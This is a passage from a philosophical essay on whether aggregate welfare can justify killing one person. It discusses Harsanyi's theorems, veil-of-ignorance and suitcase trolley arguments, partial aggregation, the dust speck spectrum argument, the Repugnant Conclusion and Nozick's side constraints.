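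None of the premises involves addition, so the sum needs explaining. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) prove the result for two people receiving fruit, and the same proof works for two patients.

Bob and Clare may each recover fully, recover partly or die. On each patient's scale, full recovery scores 1 and death scores 0. The scores in between are set by comparison with gambles. If partial recovery is as good for Bob as an 80 per cent chance of full recovery and a 20 per cent chance of death, it scores 0.8 for him. Suppose partial recovery scores 0.6 for Clare. The overall scale works in the same way, with 1 for both recovering fully and 0 for both dying.

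How good would it be if both recovered partly? Consider two treatments whose results depend on the toss of a coin.

| Treatment | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Both recover partly | Both die |
| Apart | Bob recovers partly, Clare dies | Clare recovers partly, Bob dies |

Bob has an even chance of a partial recovery under either treatment, and so does Clare. The treatments are therefore equally good for each of them, and by premise 3 they are equally good overall. By premise 2, the value of a treatment is the average of the values of its two results. Both dying has value 0, so half the value of both recovering partly equals half the value of Bob alone doing so plus half the value of Clare alone doing so. Doubling both sides shows that the value of both recovering partly is the sum of the values of each doing so alone.

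If Clare dies whatever we do, only Bob's prospects are at stake, so the overall ranking must match the ranking of his prospects. His partial recovery is therefore worth 0.8 of his full recovery. By the same reasoning, Clare's is worth 0.6 of hers. If a full recovery counts the same for either patient, each is worth 0.5, because the two together are worth 1. So two partial recoveries are worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

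The theorem also makes rejecting risk neutrality harder to defend. The cautious health official, who valued a programme by the square root of the total gain, satisfied the standard axioms of rational choice. Suppose she can either give two people 100 units each if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, or use the coin to decide which of them gets 60 units. Both people would rather have an even chance of 100 than an even chance of 60. She scores the first option at 0.5 × √200, or about 7.1, and the second at √60, or about 7.7, so she chooses the second, which is worse for both people.

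### Testing the premises

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that Harsanyi's utilities may not measure welfare. Bob's 0.8 reflects how good or bad gambles are for him. Perhaps a partial recovery gives him only half the welfare of a full one, and the 0.8 is so high because gambling with his life is bad for someone so cautious. In that case, adding up utilities isn't adding up welfare, and the theorem could just as well support prioritarianism.

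Greaves replies that before decision theory nobody had settled what it would mean for one gain in welfare to be exactly twice as large as another. Harsanyi's scale is one reasonable way to settle it, and she calls the objection "a semantic storm in a teacup". The dispute hardly affects Ruth's case. Ruth and each of the 10,000 patients stand to lose an equally good life, so the choice of scale makes no difference as long as everyone counts equally.

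But the theorem doesn't establish that everyone counts equally. Its premises would allow us to give Ruth's utility more than 10,000 times the weight of anyone else's, so a defender also needs impartiality. Gustafsson, in *Utilitarianism without Moral Aggregation*, discusses an argument that uses impartiality to show that saving more people is better, without adding anything up. Applied to Sure, it starts from the outcome in which Ruth lives and the patients die. Now swap Ruth with one patient, so that he lives and she dies with the rest. If it doesn't matter who is who, this is equally good. Then save the other 9,999 patients as well, which is better for them and worse for nobody. So it is better for all the patients to live and Ruth to die than the reverse. At no step do we compare a crowd with a single person, which makes it hard to complain, as Sen and Williams did, that the reasoning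 treats people like petrol tanks. (When each of the many has less at stake than the one, Gustafsson needs a further principle, that only the size of each person's gain or loss matters.)

Critics have also rejected the premises. Someone who values equality may prefer Together to Apart, because Together never leaves one patient alive and the other dead, and so deny premise 3. The economist Peter Diamond attacked premise 2 in 1967. If Bob and Clare both need the only available kidney, giving it to Bob may be just as good as giving it to Clare, yet tossing a coin seems better than choosing one of them. Expected utility theory doesn't allow a mixture of two equally good results to be better than either, unless we count the fairness of the toss as part of the result. Another worry is that welfare consists of goods too unlike each other to fit on one scale. *Utilitarianism with and without expected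 utility* offers a version of Harsanyi's approach to address this.

A critic gains little by allowing only small exceptions to the Pareto premise. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a decision-maker who nearly satisfies the premise has a utility close to a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. This result does not cover large exceptions.

Even if all three premises are true, the theorem only ranks prospects and implies nothing about what anyone may do. If we add that everyone counts equally, it implies that the world would be better if Ruth died and the patients lived. A believer in side constraints can accept this and still deny that Anna may kill Ruth. The defender therefore has to show that the act with the better outcome is the right one.

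### Choosing without knowing who you are

In another argument, first published in 1953, Harsanyi judges an arrangement by asking whether we would choose it if we were equally likely to be anyone it affects. Rawls later gave this kind of ignorance its usual name, the *veil of ignorance*. In Sure, 10,001 lives are at stake. A chooser who is equally likely to be any of these people has a 10,000 in 10,001 chance of living if Anna kills Ruth and a 1 in 10,001 chance if Anna doesn't. If the chooser cares about her own life, she will want Anna to kill Ruth.

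Rawls did not let people behind his veil of ignorance use probabilities, and he thought they would make the worst-off person as well off as possible. That rule gives no answer in Sure, where somebody dies either way. The usual tie-breaker, which compares the next worst off, and then the next, favours the killing.

The veil excludes the critic's concern from the start. People behind the veil ask only how well their lives will go, so if killing is wrong for some reason other than the loss of welfare, that reason can't affect their choice.

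In *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016), Caspar Hare (not the R. M. Hare of the two-level theory) makes his case without the imaginary chooser. A train will kill five people on a track unless you topple a sixth from a footbridge into its path. All six are inside suitcases that someone has shuffled, so nobody, including the six, knows who is where. Each has a 5 in 6 chance of living if you topple the suitcase on the bridge, and a 1 in 6 chance if you don't. All six would want you to topple it. Hare concludes that you should do what is best in expectation for everybody.

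He argues that it is fine to act in the expected interests of one person, and that several such acts can add up to an act that affects a group. Bentham's Bulldog illustrates this with three people in suitcases, one on a footbridge and two on the track below. Beside them is a second track with its own train and bridge, and three suitcases of sand in the matching positions. Pressing a button moves the first person to the matching position on the second track and topples whatever is on the second bridge, which stops the second train. This cuts her risk of death from 2 in 3 to 1 in 3 and affects nobody else. Two more buttons do the same for the other two people. It seems right to press each button. But if you press all three, the person on the bridge falls and saves the other two, as if you had toppled that suitcase in the first place.

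A believer in side constraints can reply that what a button does depends on which others are pressed. If you press only the first, the woman you move risks a fall for the sake of her own survival. If you press all three, somebody dies for the sake of the other two people. This is a fair reply, but it implies that once two buttons have been pressed, the believer must refuse to press the third, although pressing it would be better for the person it moves and worse for nobody.

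### From the suitcases to Ruth

Unlike someone in a suitcase, Ruth knows she is healthy, and Anna's plan takes her from almost certain survival to certain death. To bring the two cases together, suppose 10,001 people have taken a medical test and the results are in sealed envelopes. All but one have a fatal disease, and the rich man will pay for the cure if the healthy one dies. While the envelopes are sealed, even the healthy person has reason to want Anna to agree. The envelopes are then opened, and the healthy person is Ruth. A defender will ask why the killing should now be wrong.

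Some deontologists think you may topple a suitcase while that is in everyone's interest, but not once you know who is inside. Caspar Hare objects that knowing who someone is comes in degrees. You might see one red ear through a crack in the suitcase, or an outline, or half a face, and it is hard to believe that some particular glimpse makes the act wrong. Bentham's Bulldog adds that this view gives you a strong reason to shut your eyes. It would likewise give Anna a reason to leave the envelopes sealed.

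Kowalczyk (2022), in *People in Suitcases*, argues that the view also fails when choices take time. In one case, you can topple the suitcase at noon or wait until one o'clock, when everyone will have looked out and you will know who is on the bridge. If you topple it at noon, the survivors must listen to an extra hour of screaming, which will mildly traumatise them, so waiting is better. But you can predict that you will refuse at one o'clock, so you topple it at noon, which is worse for the survivors than toppling it at one and no better for anyone. You could avoid this by sticking to a plan you made while ignorant. But then whether you may kill someone today could depend on what you would have planned thirty years ago, when you didn't know who would be on the bridge. It might even be in everyone's interest for you to plan now always to save the greater number, in which case you would end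 up acting like a utilitarian.

Setiya (2020), in *Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights*, nevertheless argues that it matters morally whether a killer knows who the victim will be. He thinks the particular facts behind a reason can rationally move us more than merely knowing that such a reason exists. On this view, Anna may respond more strongly to what she knows about Ruth than to knowing that somebody would die. This fits how most of us react, though it doesn't remove the awkwardness about sealed envelopes.

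Perhaps the six people's agreement justifies toppling the suitcase. *Informed consent and the suitcase trolley problem* describes a version in which you telephone all six and each would say yes, but objects that their consent isn't informed. That seems too strict, since patients validly consent to operations without knowing whether they will be among the few who die. A better objection is that people can withdraw consent. A woman who promised a kidney may change her mind in the operating theatre, and the surgeon may not go ahead because she agreed the day before, when the odds suited her. If Ruth had agreed to the plan while her envelope was sealed, the patients could fairly complain when she backed out, but it doesn't follow that Anna could enforce the agreement by killing her.

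In the original case, Ruth has agreed to nothing. She would have agreed if she hadn't known who she was, but that doesn't bind her, just as a shop can't charge a customer for a coat he would have bought in colder weather. The defender does better to drop the appeal to consent and say that the suitcase case shows how someone with equal concern for everyone would choose. This seriously challenges people who would topple a suitcase without knowing who is in it but refuse once they know. It is less of a challenge to those who would refuse in both cases, though they have to reject an act that improves everyone's chances. Bentham's Bulldog asks what they would say about a doctor with ten unconscious patients, nine of whom have a fatal disease, and a drug that would cure those nine and kill the tenth. Surely the doctor should give all ten the drug. They can answer that the tenth patient's death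 is a side effect, whereas the train will stop only if it hits someone, but Thomson's looping track case shows how hard it is to rely heavily on that difference.

### People who may never exist

These arguments do not apply to Remote as they stand. Greaves states Harsanyi's theorem for a fixed population, and Gustafsson's principles also concern outcomes in which the same people exist. Most of the $10^{16}$ people in Remote will exist only if humanity survives. Premise 3 depends on whether a prospect is better for each person, and it is unclear how to judge this for somebody who is never born in one of the outcomes.

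We could count only the people who exist whatever Anna does. About 8 billion people are alive now, and the money has a 1 in $10^{12}$ chance of preventing the catastrophe. Even if the catastrophe would kill all of them, the money saves 0.008 lives on average, while killing Ruth takes one. On this way of counting, the killing is wrong by a wide margin.

To reverse the result, a defender must add that coming into existence can be good for someone, or at least that it makes the world better. The veil of ignorance leads to total welfare only if you might be someone who is never born, since you would then want as many good lives as possible. If you are sure to exist, you will want high average welfare, which $10^{16}$ more lives like ours would not change. Someone could therefore consistently find these arguments convincing, accept the killing in Sure, and reject it in Remote.

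### What acceptance commits a defender to

Many people who believe in side constraints would allow a killing if enough were at stake, but a utilitarian who accepts the verdict about Sure has to allow it for two lives, or for one life and a little extra happiness, provided that nothing else changes. She also has to say that if Anna kills Ruth in Sure, Anna does nothing wrong, though Ruth loses everything. Williams thought the first question was whether we accept this way of looking at the matter, rather than whether we agree with such answers, but a utilitarian who accepts the verdict has to accept both.

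People who accept the verdict don't have to support any actual killing. The verdict is conditional ("if all this is true, kill her"), and such calculations are so unreliable in practice that nobody who receives a real proposal is in a position to say that all of it is true. *What a way to go* defends the killing in its contrived case, but holds that real doctors shouldn't kill patients and that there are good utilitarian reasons for laws and norms that keep people from reasoning this way. Smart wrote that we would probably dislike and fear a man who could bring himself to frame an innocent person, even if doing so was right, because someone that tough could do great harm if he were ever tempted to act wrongly. He thought a utilitarian might consistently prefer to be too squeamish for such acts and to live among squeamish people.

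A utilitarian who takes this advice will refuse every offer like the rich man's, including any genuine one. If she refuses a genuine offer, 10,000 people will die, and by her own theory she will have done the wrong thing. She is in a similar position to a bank clerk who never opens the vault for a caller claiming to be the manager. The clerk is right to have this rule even though the caller is occasionally the manager.

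## Small benefits to many against a grave harm to one

Each patient in Sure has as much to lose as Ruth does, so someone could accept the killing there and still refuse to trade a life for small benefits, however many people receive them. A total expected-welfare maximiser cannot refuse. Suppose that if Ruth is killed, the rich man's 50 million dollars will buy a billion doses of painkiller at 5 cents each, and each dose will spare a different person an hour's headache. Ruth has perhaps 40 years to live, or about 840 million waking seconds. Killing her therefore produces more total welfare as long as sparing someone an hour's headache is worth one second of good waking life.

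### Football, headaches and dust

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a milder case, in which nobody kills anyone. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. To save him from an hour of severe pain, the station would have to cancel part of a football broadcast that very many people are enjoying. Chappell and Meissner (2023), who defend utilitarianism in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, grant that the size of the audience intuitively doesn't matter. But on the total-welfare view, if Jones's hour of pain is a million times as bad as one viewer missing part of the match, the station should leave him in pain whenever more than a million people are watching. Since nobody would be attacking Jones, a critic can't attribute this result to the view's lack of side constraints.

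Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, imagines a vast number of people with fairly minor headaches that will last another hour unless someone kills an innocent person, which would end them at once. *Life for headaches* is the claim that the killing would be permissible if some large but finite number of people had headaches. People who believe in side constraints can reject this claim and still agree that one death would be a better outcome than all the headaches. A consequentialist can't separate whether the killing is permissible from which outcome is better, so to reject life for headaches she has to say that one premature death is worse than any number of minor headaches. She can't avoid this by saying that deaths and headaches are incomparable, because if neither outcome is better, any reason she has to forbid the killing is equally a reason to forbid letting the headaches go on.

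Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, posed a more extreme choice on the forum LessWrong, in *How bad is the torture option?* He asked whether readers would prefer that one person be horribly tortured for fifty years, or that 3^^^3 people each get a dust speck in the eye, which irritates them for a fraction of a second. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, $3^{3^{3^{\cdots}}}$, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Yudkowsky chooses the torture. In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, he explains that he had ruled out distant consequences, such as a speck that makes a driver crash.

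He could have used a much smaller number. One reader estimated that a moment of torture is 524,288 times as bad as a speck, and that we have about ten moments of awareness a second. Fifty years contain about 16 billion such moments, so about $8 \times 10^{15}$ specks would match the torture. A speck for each of the $10^{16}$ people in Remote would be enough. These figures are guesses, but if torture is only finitely many times as bad as a speck, some finite number of specks would match it.

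### Separate people

Adding up benefits and harms seems natural within one life. We put up with an unpleasant hour at the dentist to avoid worse pain later. John Rawls complained that utilitarianism extends this reasoning to a whole society, as if it were one person, and so "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Nozick similarly objected that the person who is sacrificed is not compensated. The dentist's patient benefits from her own pain, but Ruth has only one life and gets nothing for losing it.

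Chappell and Meissner reply that everyone who needs help is also a separate person with only one life. Those who would tax the rich to help the poor already accept that we may sometimes burden one person to benefit another. This is a good answer when the people who benefit are dying, but it is less convincing when they have headaches, because a critic can also say that the billion are separate people, and none of them has more than a headache.

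Another version of the complaint is that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable. In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell imagines Connie, who has enough anti-venom for only one of two poisoned people. Because the total will be the same whichever she saves, she is as indifferent as she would be between a 20-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that there is something badly wrong with Connie's attitude, but denies that utilitarians must share it. They can treat each person's interests as a distinct good, valuable for that person's sake, instead of valuing only the total. Connie should then feel torn, because she has equally strong reasons to save each person and will fail one of them whatever she does. Similarly, an art lover might smother a fire with one painting to save five others and still regret losing that one.

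So we can compare two goods without thinking that either could replace the other. This answers Sen and Williams's objection that utilitarianism treats people like petrol tanks. Chappell would also let the theory count thwarting someone's life plans as a harm in itself, so that creating an equally happy new person would not make up for killing Ruth. But these changes affect what Anna should feel more than what she should do. Under the revised theory, she would mourn Ruth for Ruth's sake, but she should still kill her if that would prevent enough headaches.

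A critic could stop adding up benefits across people and compare people one at a time. The philosopher Thomas Nagel described choosing the outcome that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable. That gives the right answer about Jones, but taken literally it would have us give a lollipop to the most miserable person on Earth instead of preventing a nuclear war that would leave that person unharmed. Derek Parfit thought we should still add benefits, but give extra weight to those of the badly off, and so help Jones because he is much worse off than the viewers. Parfit would give five more years of life to each of a million children with cancer rather than fifty more years to one adult, a choice that is hard to explain without adding. Yet if the extra weight is finite, a large enough audience will still outweigh Jones.

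### Claims that are close enough to count

Many people would add up benefits to different people in some cases but not in others. They would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save that one person rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a principle that explains both judgements. It is a form of *partial aggregation*, the view that a claim counts only if it is close enough in strength to the strongest claim against it.

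As *On Limited Aggregation* states the principle, everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim to help, which is stronger the more help would improve her life and the worse off she would be without it. When we can't satisfy everyone, we ignore claims that are too weak compared with the strongest competing one, add up the rest, and satisfy the group of claims with the greatest total.

An hour's headache is nowhere near as serious as a death, so on this view the billion headaches count for nothing and Anna must not kill Ruth to relieve them. In Sure, each patient stands to lose as much as Ruth, so all 10,000 claims count and the view does not rule out the killing. Someone who thinks Anna must not kill Ruth in Sure therefore needs an objection other than the one to adding up small benefits.

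Partial aggregation can block even Sure if we discount each person's claim by their chance of benefiting. Suppose nobody yet knows who will need the treatment, and the 10,000 patients will come at random from the 8 billion people alive. Each of us then has a 1 in 800,000 chance of being saved. If we would gain 40 years, that chance is worth about 26 minutes of life, which looks too little to weigh against Ruth's death. But counting claims this way would also mean curing one dying patient before vaccinating everyone against a rare disease that would kill 10,000 of them. Few people attracted to partial aggregation would want that.

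Voorhoeve decides which smaller claims count against a larger one by asking whether the person with the smaller claim could permissibly put it first. I may save my own arm instead of a stranger's life, but I may not let a stranger die to cure my headache. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, he similarly asks whether we could sympathise with that person's wish to put her own claim first. Schönherr (2018), in *Still Lives for Headaches*, objects that an official deciding between my arm and a stranger's life has no personal stake in the choice. I can agree that she should save the stranger, even though I would have been allowed to save my arm. So it is unclear why limits on favouring ourselves should determine which claims she adds up. Voorhoeve could reply that the test only identifies which claims are serious and does not give the official my permission to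 be partial.

The view also has odd results when strong and weak claims are mixed, because adding the same claim to both sides can reverse which group we should save. Suppose a claim counts if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest claim on the other side. We can save either 100 people with claims of strength 10 or 20 people with claims of strength 40. All the claims count, so we should save the 100, whose claims total 1,000 against 800. Now add to each group one person who will die without help, with a claim of strength 100. The claims of strength 10 no longer count, so the larger group's total falls to 100 while the smaller group's rises to 900, and we should save the smaller group.

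Parfit objected to the principle that we should give one person another year of life rather than give any number of other people another minute each. Suppose a community of just over a million people faces this choice once for each member. A year is about half a million minutes, so if the community follows the principle every time, everyone gains one year instead of the roughly two years they would gain from the minutes, and everyone is worse off.

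A critic can reply that she would choose the minutes for the whole series and the year in a single case. Parfit thought a principle that changed with context in this way could only be a rule of thumb. Chappell and Meissner add that a minute for everyone is worth the same however often we have given one before, so if the minutes are better on average over the series, they are better each time. This would persuade someone who already thinks separate gains add up in this way. Partial aggregationists don't think so, but they still have to explain why a million choices, each of them right, should together be worse for everyone.

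### From torture to dust specks

The strongest argument for adding small harms doesn't mention sums. It is the *spectrum argument*, and it moves from torture to dust specks through a series of small changes:

1. It is bad for one person to suffer fifty years of torture.
2. *Replacement*: if we make suffering very slightly milder and inflict it on 100,000 times as many people, the result is worse.
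3. A finite number of such changes leads from torture down to dust specks.
4. *Transitivity*: if one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, the first is worse than the third.
5. So there is some number of people for whom a dust speck each would be worse than one person's fifty years of torture.

The claim about a finite number of changes is needed because, as the philosopher John Broome pointed out, a series can go on forever without passing a certain level. If each change were half the size of the one before, we might never get below a bad migraine. Equal steps avoid this problem. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, imagines one person in water at 200 degrees, then 100 people at 199.99 degrees, then 10,000 at 199.98. If these are degrees Fahrenheit, then after 9,000 steps there are $10^{18,000}$ people in water at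 110 degrees, the temperature of an uncomfortably hot bath. That is far more people than atoms in the observable universe, but far fewer than 3^^^3.

The conclusion follows from the other four claims, and hardly anyone denies that torture is bad or that the steps could be equal. So we must either accept the conclusion, reject Transitivity, or find a change for which Replacement fails.

Giving up *Transitivity* lets us say that each change makes things worse but that the specks are still better than the torture. Norcross imagines a driver who must send a runaway trolley down one of three tracks, where it will kill one person, break a million people's legs, or give ten billion people mild headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then whichever track he chooses, he should have chosen another.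 Someone with circular preferences like these might also pay a little for each swap until she was back where she started, with less money.

Partial aggregationists may have to accept such circles. If lost legs are close enough to death to count against it, and broken ankles are close enough to lost legs but not to death, then enough lost legs outweigh a death, enough broken ankles outweigh those lost legs, and no number of broken ankles outweighs a death. They can say that these are judgements about whom to help, not about which outcome is better, but someone who can prevent only one of the three harms still has to choose which.

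The philosopher Theron Pummer raises another difficulty, which remains even if we reject Transitivity. Enough people suffering something almost as bad as torture would be worse than one person's torture, but no number of people suffering a dust speck would be. So if we compare each kind of suffering directly with the torture, somewhere we must go from kinds that could outweigh it, given enough people, to kinds that never could, although the two kinds on either side of the boundary are almost indistinguishable. We might say that the boundary is vague, like the one between being bald and not being bald, but it is strange for such a slight difference to matter so much.

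Anyone who denies *Replacement* has to say where it fails. In *Headaches, Lives and Value*, Dorsey (2009) argues that no number of headaches outweighs the loss of a good life. On his view, death and constant migraines wreck the major projects that give a life its shape, while mild headaches do not. Schönherr objects with the example of Bob, who wants to become a trombonist but will have headaches that make him take up the flute instead. We can prevent either Bob's headaches or headaches for everyone in the world that stop just short of ruining anyone's projects. It would surely be wrong to prevent Bob's. The problem is not due to vagueness, since a million people could have terrible migraines for a month and clearly keep all their projects.

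A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post compares pain to radiation. A trillion radio waves can't knock an electron loose as a single gamma ray can, so perhaps a trillion irritations can't add up to agony. That is true in the sense that no single person would be in agony. But the spectrum argument concludes only that the specks would be worse in total, not that they would produce agony, and the physics of radiation has no bearing on whether they would be worse.

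If we give torture absolute priority over specks, small harms will also almost never affect our decisions because, as Yudkowsky argues, any tiny chance of affecting the more important kind of harm would always decide the matter. Bentham's Bulldog, following Michael Huemer, compares sparing everyone on Earth a painfully stubbed toe with an absurdly small chance of preventing one torture. Preventing the stubbed toes seems better. If the same choice arises in enough separate galaxies, and preventing the stubbed toes is better in each, then it is better overall, even though the small chances add up to about one torture prevented in expectation. A critic could deny that what is better in each galaxy must be better overall, though this is harder when the galaxies don't affect one another.

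*Accepting the conclusion* is less strange than it sounds, according to Norcross, because we already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives, and the main cost would be longer journeys. Yet most people don't think the government is obliged to impose one. We don't know who will die because of faster traffic, but that makes no moral difference, since a governor who uses a hydrogen bomb to kill the unknown survivors of a disaster does no less wrong than one who first finds out their names. Some of the people killed by faster traffic are children or pedestrians who neither chose the risk nor gained anything from the speed.

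The speed-limit comparison works well against a consequentialist who thinks a death is worse than any amount of inconvenience. It is weaker against someone who thinks killing is worse than failing to prevent deaths, since a legislature that leaves the limit unchanged kills nobody. Many drivers would also accept the risk for themselves, but Ruth does not.

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that one death is better than five million people each having a moderate headache for a day. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one in a million risk of dying, because those risks would kill five people on average. It is also better for five million people each to run that risk than for each to have the headache, since most of us would run it to avoid the headache. The argument relies on much the same thought as Harsanyi's Pareto premise,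 that what improves everyone's prospects is better overall. Anyone who rejects the conclusion may have to tell five million people to put up with their headaches although each of them would rather take the risk.

Defenders of maximisation attribute our horror at choosing the torture to our insensitivity to large numbers. This is plausible, since nobody can picture 3^^^3 of anything. The explanation is less convincing for Jones, because we can picture a football crowd fairly well and most of us would still turn off the match to spare him.

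### Terrible lives and barely good ones

Small benefits can also take the form of additional lives. Parfit's *Repugnant Conclusion* is that, for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. The *Very Repugnant Conclusion* is that, for any number of excellent lives and any number of lives full of terrible suffering, it would be better to have the lives of suffering plus enough lives barely worth living than to have the excellent lives.

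Maximising total welfare implies that enough people with slightly positive welfare can outweigh the very negative welfare of others. Ten billion people at welfare 100 have a total of $10^{12}$, and ten billion at −100 have a total of $-10^{12}$. Adding more than 20 trillion people at 0.1 to the second population gives it a higher total than the first.

The same arithmetic leads to a much uglier verdict in a variant of Remote. Suppose that if humanity survives, one future person in 10,000 will live in torment at −100 and everyone else will have a life at 0.1. Total welfare for $10^{16}$ people is about $9 \times 10^{14}$, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is worth about 900. If Ruth's remaining life is worth 100, the rule still requires Anna to kill her.

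Critics who give up the total view for another way of ranking populations face similar problems. One argument for the Repugnant Conclusion starts with ten billion people at welfare level 100. Suppose we raise them all to 101 and add ten trillion people at 0.1, whose lives are worth living. This seems to be an improvement, since it is better for all the original people and the new people have no reason to complain. Suppose we then put everyone at 0.21. This seems to be an improvement too, since welfare is now equal and both the total and the average are slightly higher. By Transitivity, about ten trillion people at 0.21 are better than ten billion at 100. To avoid this, we have to reject Transitivity or deny that one of the changes was an improvement. Yew-Kwang Ng, Gustaf Arrhenius and others have proved more general results, in which avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion always requires rejecting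 at least one very plausible principle.

Someone who cares about average welfare will deny that adding the ten trillion people was an improvement. But Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, point out that we normally add people to an existing population, and that the average view then has repugnant implications of its own. Suppose 1,000 people already exist with welfare of −10, and we can add one of two groups.

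| Group added | Average welfare afterwards | Total welfare afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 100 | −8.9 | −9,000 |
| 10 people at −100 and 10,000 people at 0.1 | −0.9 | −10,000 |

The average view favours creating the ten terrible lives, because the 10,000 barely good ones raise the average so much. With these numbers, the total view favours the ten excellent lives.

Budolfson and Spears prove that a wide family of theories implies it is sometimes better to add terrible lives and enough barely good ones than to add excellent lives. The family includes total, average and critical-level versions of utilitarianism, prioritarianism and egalitarianism. For each theory, this holds for at least one existing population, which may be empty. Roughly, these theories all imply that enough added people at one level of welfare will outweigh everyone else.

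A theory can escape the proof by giving some people or some goods special priority, but the results are no more attractive. Caring only about the worst-off person leads back to the lollipop case. If a little of some superior good outweighs any amount of an inferior one, then an extra minute of opera for one person who already has plenty could justify giving everybody else a life of severe intestinal pain.

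Budolfson and Spears conclude that the Repugnant Conclusion is not evidence against any theory of which populations are better, because no plausible theory avoids it. This weakens the objection to the total view, because if two theories have the same horrible implication, that implication is no reason to switch from one to the other.

They may go too far in calling it no evidence at all. The average view recommends terrible lives in the example only because most of the existing people already have lives worse than nothing, and a critic may find that much less repugnant than preferring terrible lives in an otherwise empty world. Perhaps all the theories in the family are false, and no ranking of populations by welfare alone is correct. The proofs concern which populations are better and leave open what we may do to bring them about. Someone who thinks that Anna may not kill Ruth even to make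 the world better can therefore wait for the ranking to be settled.

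## Limits on what may be done to a person

People who think Anna must not kill Ruth even to make the world better usually believe in side constraints, an idea Nozick developed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*.

### Constraints and goals

A utilitarian might answer the objection that utilitarianism ignores rights by counting violations of rights as bad, giving serious ones more weight, and minimising the total. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" and thought it wrongly treated respect for rights as a goal rather than as a limit on how we may pursue our goals. If punishing an innocent man would stop a deadly riot, as in McCloskey's case, the theory still requires us to punish him, because this violates fewer rights than the riot would.

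A side constraint instead limits the acts a person may choose from, and she may pursue her goals, including the greatest expected welfare, only among the acts that remain. Anna therefore rules out killing Ruth before she compares anything, so she doesn't need to know how many patients the treatment would save or how likely it is to work. Her answer is the same in Sure, Likely and Remote, and the rich man can't change it by offering more. She can then use expected welfare to choose between raising money, giving some of her own and training as a nurse.

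In the funding case as it stands, a utilitarian of rights might also refuse to kill Ruth. The patients are dying of a disease, which violates nobody's rights, so killing her would add a violation and prevent none. The two views differ if the rich man has hired five assassins to kill five other people and will call them off if Anna kills Ruth. The utilitarian of rights must then kill her, but the side constraint still forbids it. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, follows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler in defining constraints by this feature. For example, a moral view contains a constraint against breaking promises if it forbids me to break a promise even to stop two other people from each breaking one that matters just as much.

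Nozick defended constraints by contrasting people with tools. If a neighbour lends me a saw on condition that I use it only for very profitable jobs, the saw is still a tool. It would stop being a tool for a given use only if nothing could override the restriction on that use. He thought people are separate individuals, not resources for one another.

This seems to call for constraints that never give way. Yet Nozick wrote in a footnote that he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether we may violate them to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) accuses him of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". The fact that Ruth has only one life may be a strong reason not to sacrifice her, but one that other reasons could outweigh.

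### Preventing five murders by committing one

If murder is so bad, why shouldn't Anna commit one to prevent five? Philosophers call this puzzle the *paradox of deontology*. Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, describes the intuition behind constraints, which is that Anna has the same obligation not to murder as the people she could stop, and preventing their murders doesn't justify hers. Scheffler found this hard to square with an ordinary idea of rationality, on which someone who accepts a goal should, other things being equal, choose the option that achieves it better. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics*, he argued in 1982 that we can defend permissions to do less than the best but not constraints. In 1985 he denied that Foot had removed the paradox.

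Some deontologists answer that Anna's duty is to avoid committing murder, not to reduce the number of murders. Portmore argues that each of us ought to have the end that there be fewer murders, but should care more about not committing any ourselves. This second end is *agent-relative*, because it differs from person to person. Anna's is that Anna doesn't kill, and each assassin ought to have the corresponding end about himself. Refusing to kill Ruth then best achieves the ends Anna ought to have, so Scheffler's idea of rationality no longer counts against her. Portmore regards the result as a form of consequentialism, in which an act is permissible if the agent ought not to prefer the prospects of any alternative.

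This can sound self-regarding, as if five people should die so that Anna won't have killed anyone. It also has trouble with Thomson's surgeon who poisoned the five patients herself, because if her end is to kill as few people as possible over her lifetime, that favours operating. To agree with Thomson that she must not operate, we need a narrower end, such as not killing anybody *now*, and it isn't obvious why the timing should matter so much.

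Other deontologists explain the constraint by a fact about the victim. On this view, Anna is constrained because Ruth isn't available for other people's purposes, which would be just as true if Anna cared nothing for her own record. Nozick pointed out that Kant told us always to treat people as ends, rather than to minimise the number of people whom anyone treats as a means. Portmore, drawing on the philosopher Frances Kamm, describes people as inviolable to different degrees. A person is more inviolable when there are fewer purposes for which others may kill her.

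On this view, the assassins' five victims are as inviolable as Ruth, since the assassins wrong them by killing them. If Anna were allowed to kill Ruth to save the five, everyone would be a little less inviolable, including the five. This makes better sense of why Ruth could complain of Anna's act. But the status does the five no good once they are dead, and we could also honour people by requiring others to rescue them whatever it takes. A defender of inviolability has to explain why being safe from sacrifice is a more important status than being owed rescue.

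### What a bystander should hope for

*The Rights Objection* argues that a benevolent observer watching Anna decide should want the five to live. According to the *hope objection*, it is hard to see how a moral rule could matter more than what such an observer should hope for.

Chappell distinguishes two replies in *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, a post about his paper *Preference and Prevention*. *Quiet* deontologists accept that bystanders should hope Anna kills Ruth, but hold that the constraint gives a reason only to Anna. This view fits naturally with the agent-relative answer. *Robust* deontologists think that bystanders should also want Anna to refuse, which fits better with the victim-centred answer. If Anna must respect Ruth's dignity, it would be odd for everyone else to hope that Anna kills her.

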